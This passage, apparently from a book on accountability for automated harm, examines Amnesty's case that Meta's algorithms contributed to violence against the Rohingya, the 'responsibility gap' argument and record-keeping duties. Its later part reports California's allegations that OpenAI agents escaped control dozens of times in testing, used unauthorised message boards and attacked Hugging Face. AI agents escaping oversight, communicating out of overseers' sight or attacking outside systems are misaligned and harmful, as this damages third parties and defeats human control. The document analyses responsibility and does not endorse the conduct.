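Amnesty International's report on Facebook's owner, Meta, is probably the fullest attempt by a human rights organisation to attribute responsibility for harm involving an automated system. In 2017 Myanmar's security forces killed thousands of Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. To hold Meta partly responsible, Amnesty had to show that hatred on Facebook made the violence more likely, that Facebook's software spread the hatred, and that Meta should have known this and acted.

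Its researchers interviewed 10 Rohingya activists and refugees and 12 other people, including former Meta staff and activists who had worked in Myanmar. They also studied the Facebook Papers, internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021.

To link posts to violence, the researchers relied on UN investigators, who had called the role of social media significant, and on academic work about genocide. One study they cite found that killings in Rwanda were 65% to 77% higher in villages that received broadcasts from a radio station inciting hatred. This is evidence of raised risk, but it comes from another country and medium. Victoire Rio, whose research on Myanmar the report uses heavily, wrote that it was difficult to tie the 2017 violence to individual Facebook posts.

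The evidence about the software came from several places:

| Evidence | Place and date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Activists saw that stickers meant to counter hateful posts made the posts more visible, apparently because the software counted them as signs of interest | Myanmar, 2014 | They were inferring how the software worked |
| Facebook's researchers attributed 64% of joins to extremist groups to its recommendations | A presentation that discussed German political groups, 2016 | It did not concern Myanmar |
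| Established news outlets fell from six of the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook to two, after Facebook began paying publishers according to clicks and views | Myanmar, 2015 to 2017 | Other changes in the news business may have played a part |
| More than 70% of views of a video by U Wirathu, a leading anti-Rohingya figure, came from automatic recommendations | Myanmar, 2020 | Meta measured it three years after the violence |

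Each of the four items has a different gap, but all four support the same conclusion. Amnesty International lacked data on what Facebook's software promoted in Myanmar in 2017. An aid worker's memory of a news feed full of hatred is useful, but he could not tell whether the software had put those posts there or whether he would have seen them anyway. Meta could presumably have settled this from its own records, if it still had them.

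The evidence of what Meta knew is much stronger. Activists raised hate speech in Myanmar with the company every year from 2012 to 2017. In July 2014, when the company had one Burmese-speaking moderator for the country, a false rumour on Facebook set off deadly riots in Mandalay. In May 2015 David Madden, who had founded a technology centre in Myanmar, told staff at Meta's headquarters that Facebook risked playing the part radio had played in Rwanda. He repeated the warning in January 2017, seven months before the worst violence began. Several of these accounts come from activists who worked together, so they are not fully independent, but the dates of the meetings are known and Meta's staff attended them.

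Before the violence, Meta did little more than translate its rules into Burmese and release the stickers. It later developed emergency measures that reduce how far its software spreads posts, and used one in Myanmar after finding the Wirathu video. This shows that such a measure was technically possible, though not that Meta had one ready in 2017.

Amnesty International concluded from all this that Meta had "substantially contributed" to the harms and owed the Rohingya a remedy. Its summary of the report, *Myanmar*, also states that the algorithms substantially increased the risk of mass violence. The claim about risk is easier to defend, because a finding of contribution also requires that the increased risk helped to cause the harms. That seems more likely than not, given Facebook's dominance in Myanmar and the amount of incitement on it. Without the 2017 data, it is harder to show that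 the contribution was substantial, since the army had its own motives and had attacked the Rohingya before.

Amnesty handled the right of reply better than it did in Ukraine that summer. It sent Meta questions on May 20, 2022 and the allegations on June 14, and published in September. Meta declined to answer the allegations. It said it had invested significantly in Myanmar in response to the events of 2017, but could not discuss the earlier period because of lawsuits. That is a real reason for silence, so the refusal is poor evidence of guilt, but Amnesty's account of what Meta knew went unanswered. The company had already admitted in 2018 that it hadn't done enough to stop people using Facebook to incite violence.

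The finding has not led to compensation from an American court. A trial judge dismissed a suit against Meta by Rohingya refugees because they had filed it too late, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*. In April 2026 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, upheld the dismissal in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, but based its decision on Section 230, a US law that protects online companies from liability for what their users publish. Neither ground required the judges to decide whether Meta had contributed to the violence. A chatbot company would probably find it harder to use Section 230 as a defence, because its own product writes the replies.

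### When nobody chose the act

People wrote the hateful posts on Facebook, but when software refuses 340 claims, perhaps nobody decided to refuse any of them. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". Their makers can't fully predict or control what the machines will do, so it seems unfair to blame the makers, and it makes no sense to blame the machines.

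This is a serious objection to blaming an engineer for one particular refusal, but a much weaker one to holding an organisation responsible for a kind of harm it could have foreseen. Someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground is still at fault even if they couldn't predict which child would pick it up.

California made an argument of this sort on November 16, 2026, when it sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The attack happened during testing, but the reasoning would apply equally to a product on sale. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), he argues that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in an environment with known flaws, and ignored signs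 in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping. He doesn't need to show that anyone expected hundreds of agents to attack that particular company.

The suit also alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Only those incidents that OpenAI knew about before July would support the claim that it should have expected the attack. The agents' use of unauthorised message boards from May onwards is better evidence, provided someone at OpenAI knew or should have known about it at the time.

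OpenAI answered that it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It also objected that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. That may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but it doesn't help OpenAI much on foreseeability, because if every major lab knew before the attack that agents could behave this way, OpenAI could have foreseen it too.

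Hindsight can make almost any accident look foreseeable. A monitor can guard against this by relying on documents that predate the harm and by checking how many similar warnings were not followed by harm. If a company received 5,000 warnings a year and one turned out to be right, its failure to act on that one is weaker evidence of fault than it first appears.

Leaving a system unchanged after a warning is also a choice. Suppose that by the end of March the welfare office's software had refused 100 claims and a tribunal had overturned 30 of those refusals. The office left the software unchanged, and the software refused another 240 claims. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen the first errors, but from April somebody decided to keep using a tool that had been wrong at least 30 times in 100. Ruggie made the same point about Facebook in 2018. He thought a company might unwittingly get even a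 serious case wrong once or twice, but that persistent refusal to change made a finding of contribution "inescapable".

Some harms are nobody's fault, such as those caused by the first failure of a carefully tested system. A monitor can still call for a remedy, because a tenant wrongly refused help with her rent needs that refusal corrected whether or not anyone was at fault.

An organisation could create its own responsibility gap by not keeping records. In the Velásquez case, the Inter-American Court ruled that a state can't defend itself by citing a lack of evidence that only the state could supply. If a party deliberately destroys evidence, American courts can let a jury assume that the evidence would have hurt that party's case. California accuses OpenAI of withholding evidence rather than destroying it, and Smalley quotes the state's complaint that the company answered subpoenas with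 "just a smattering of publicly available information" and a few other documents.

A monitor should be more cautious than a court, because she can't question anyone under oath about why a record is missing. If the welfare office kept no log of the 340 refusals, she can't conclude that the software was wrong about any of them. But she can use the office's reply to her request for the log to establish that it used software to decide whether people could pay their rent and kept no record that would let them challenge the result.
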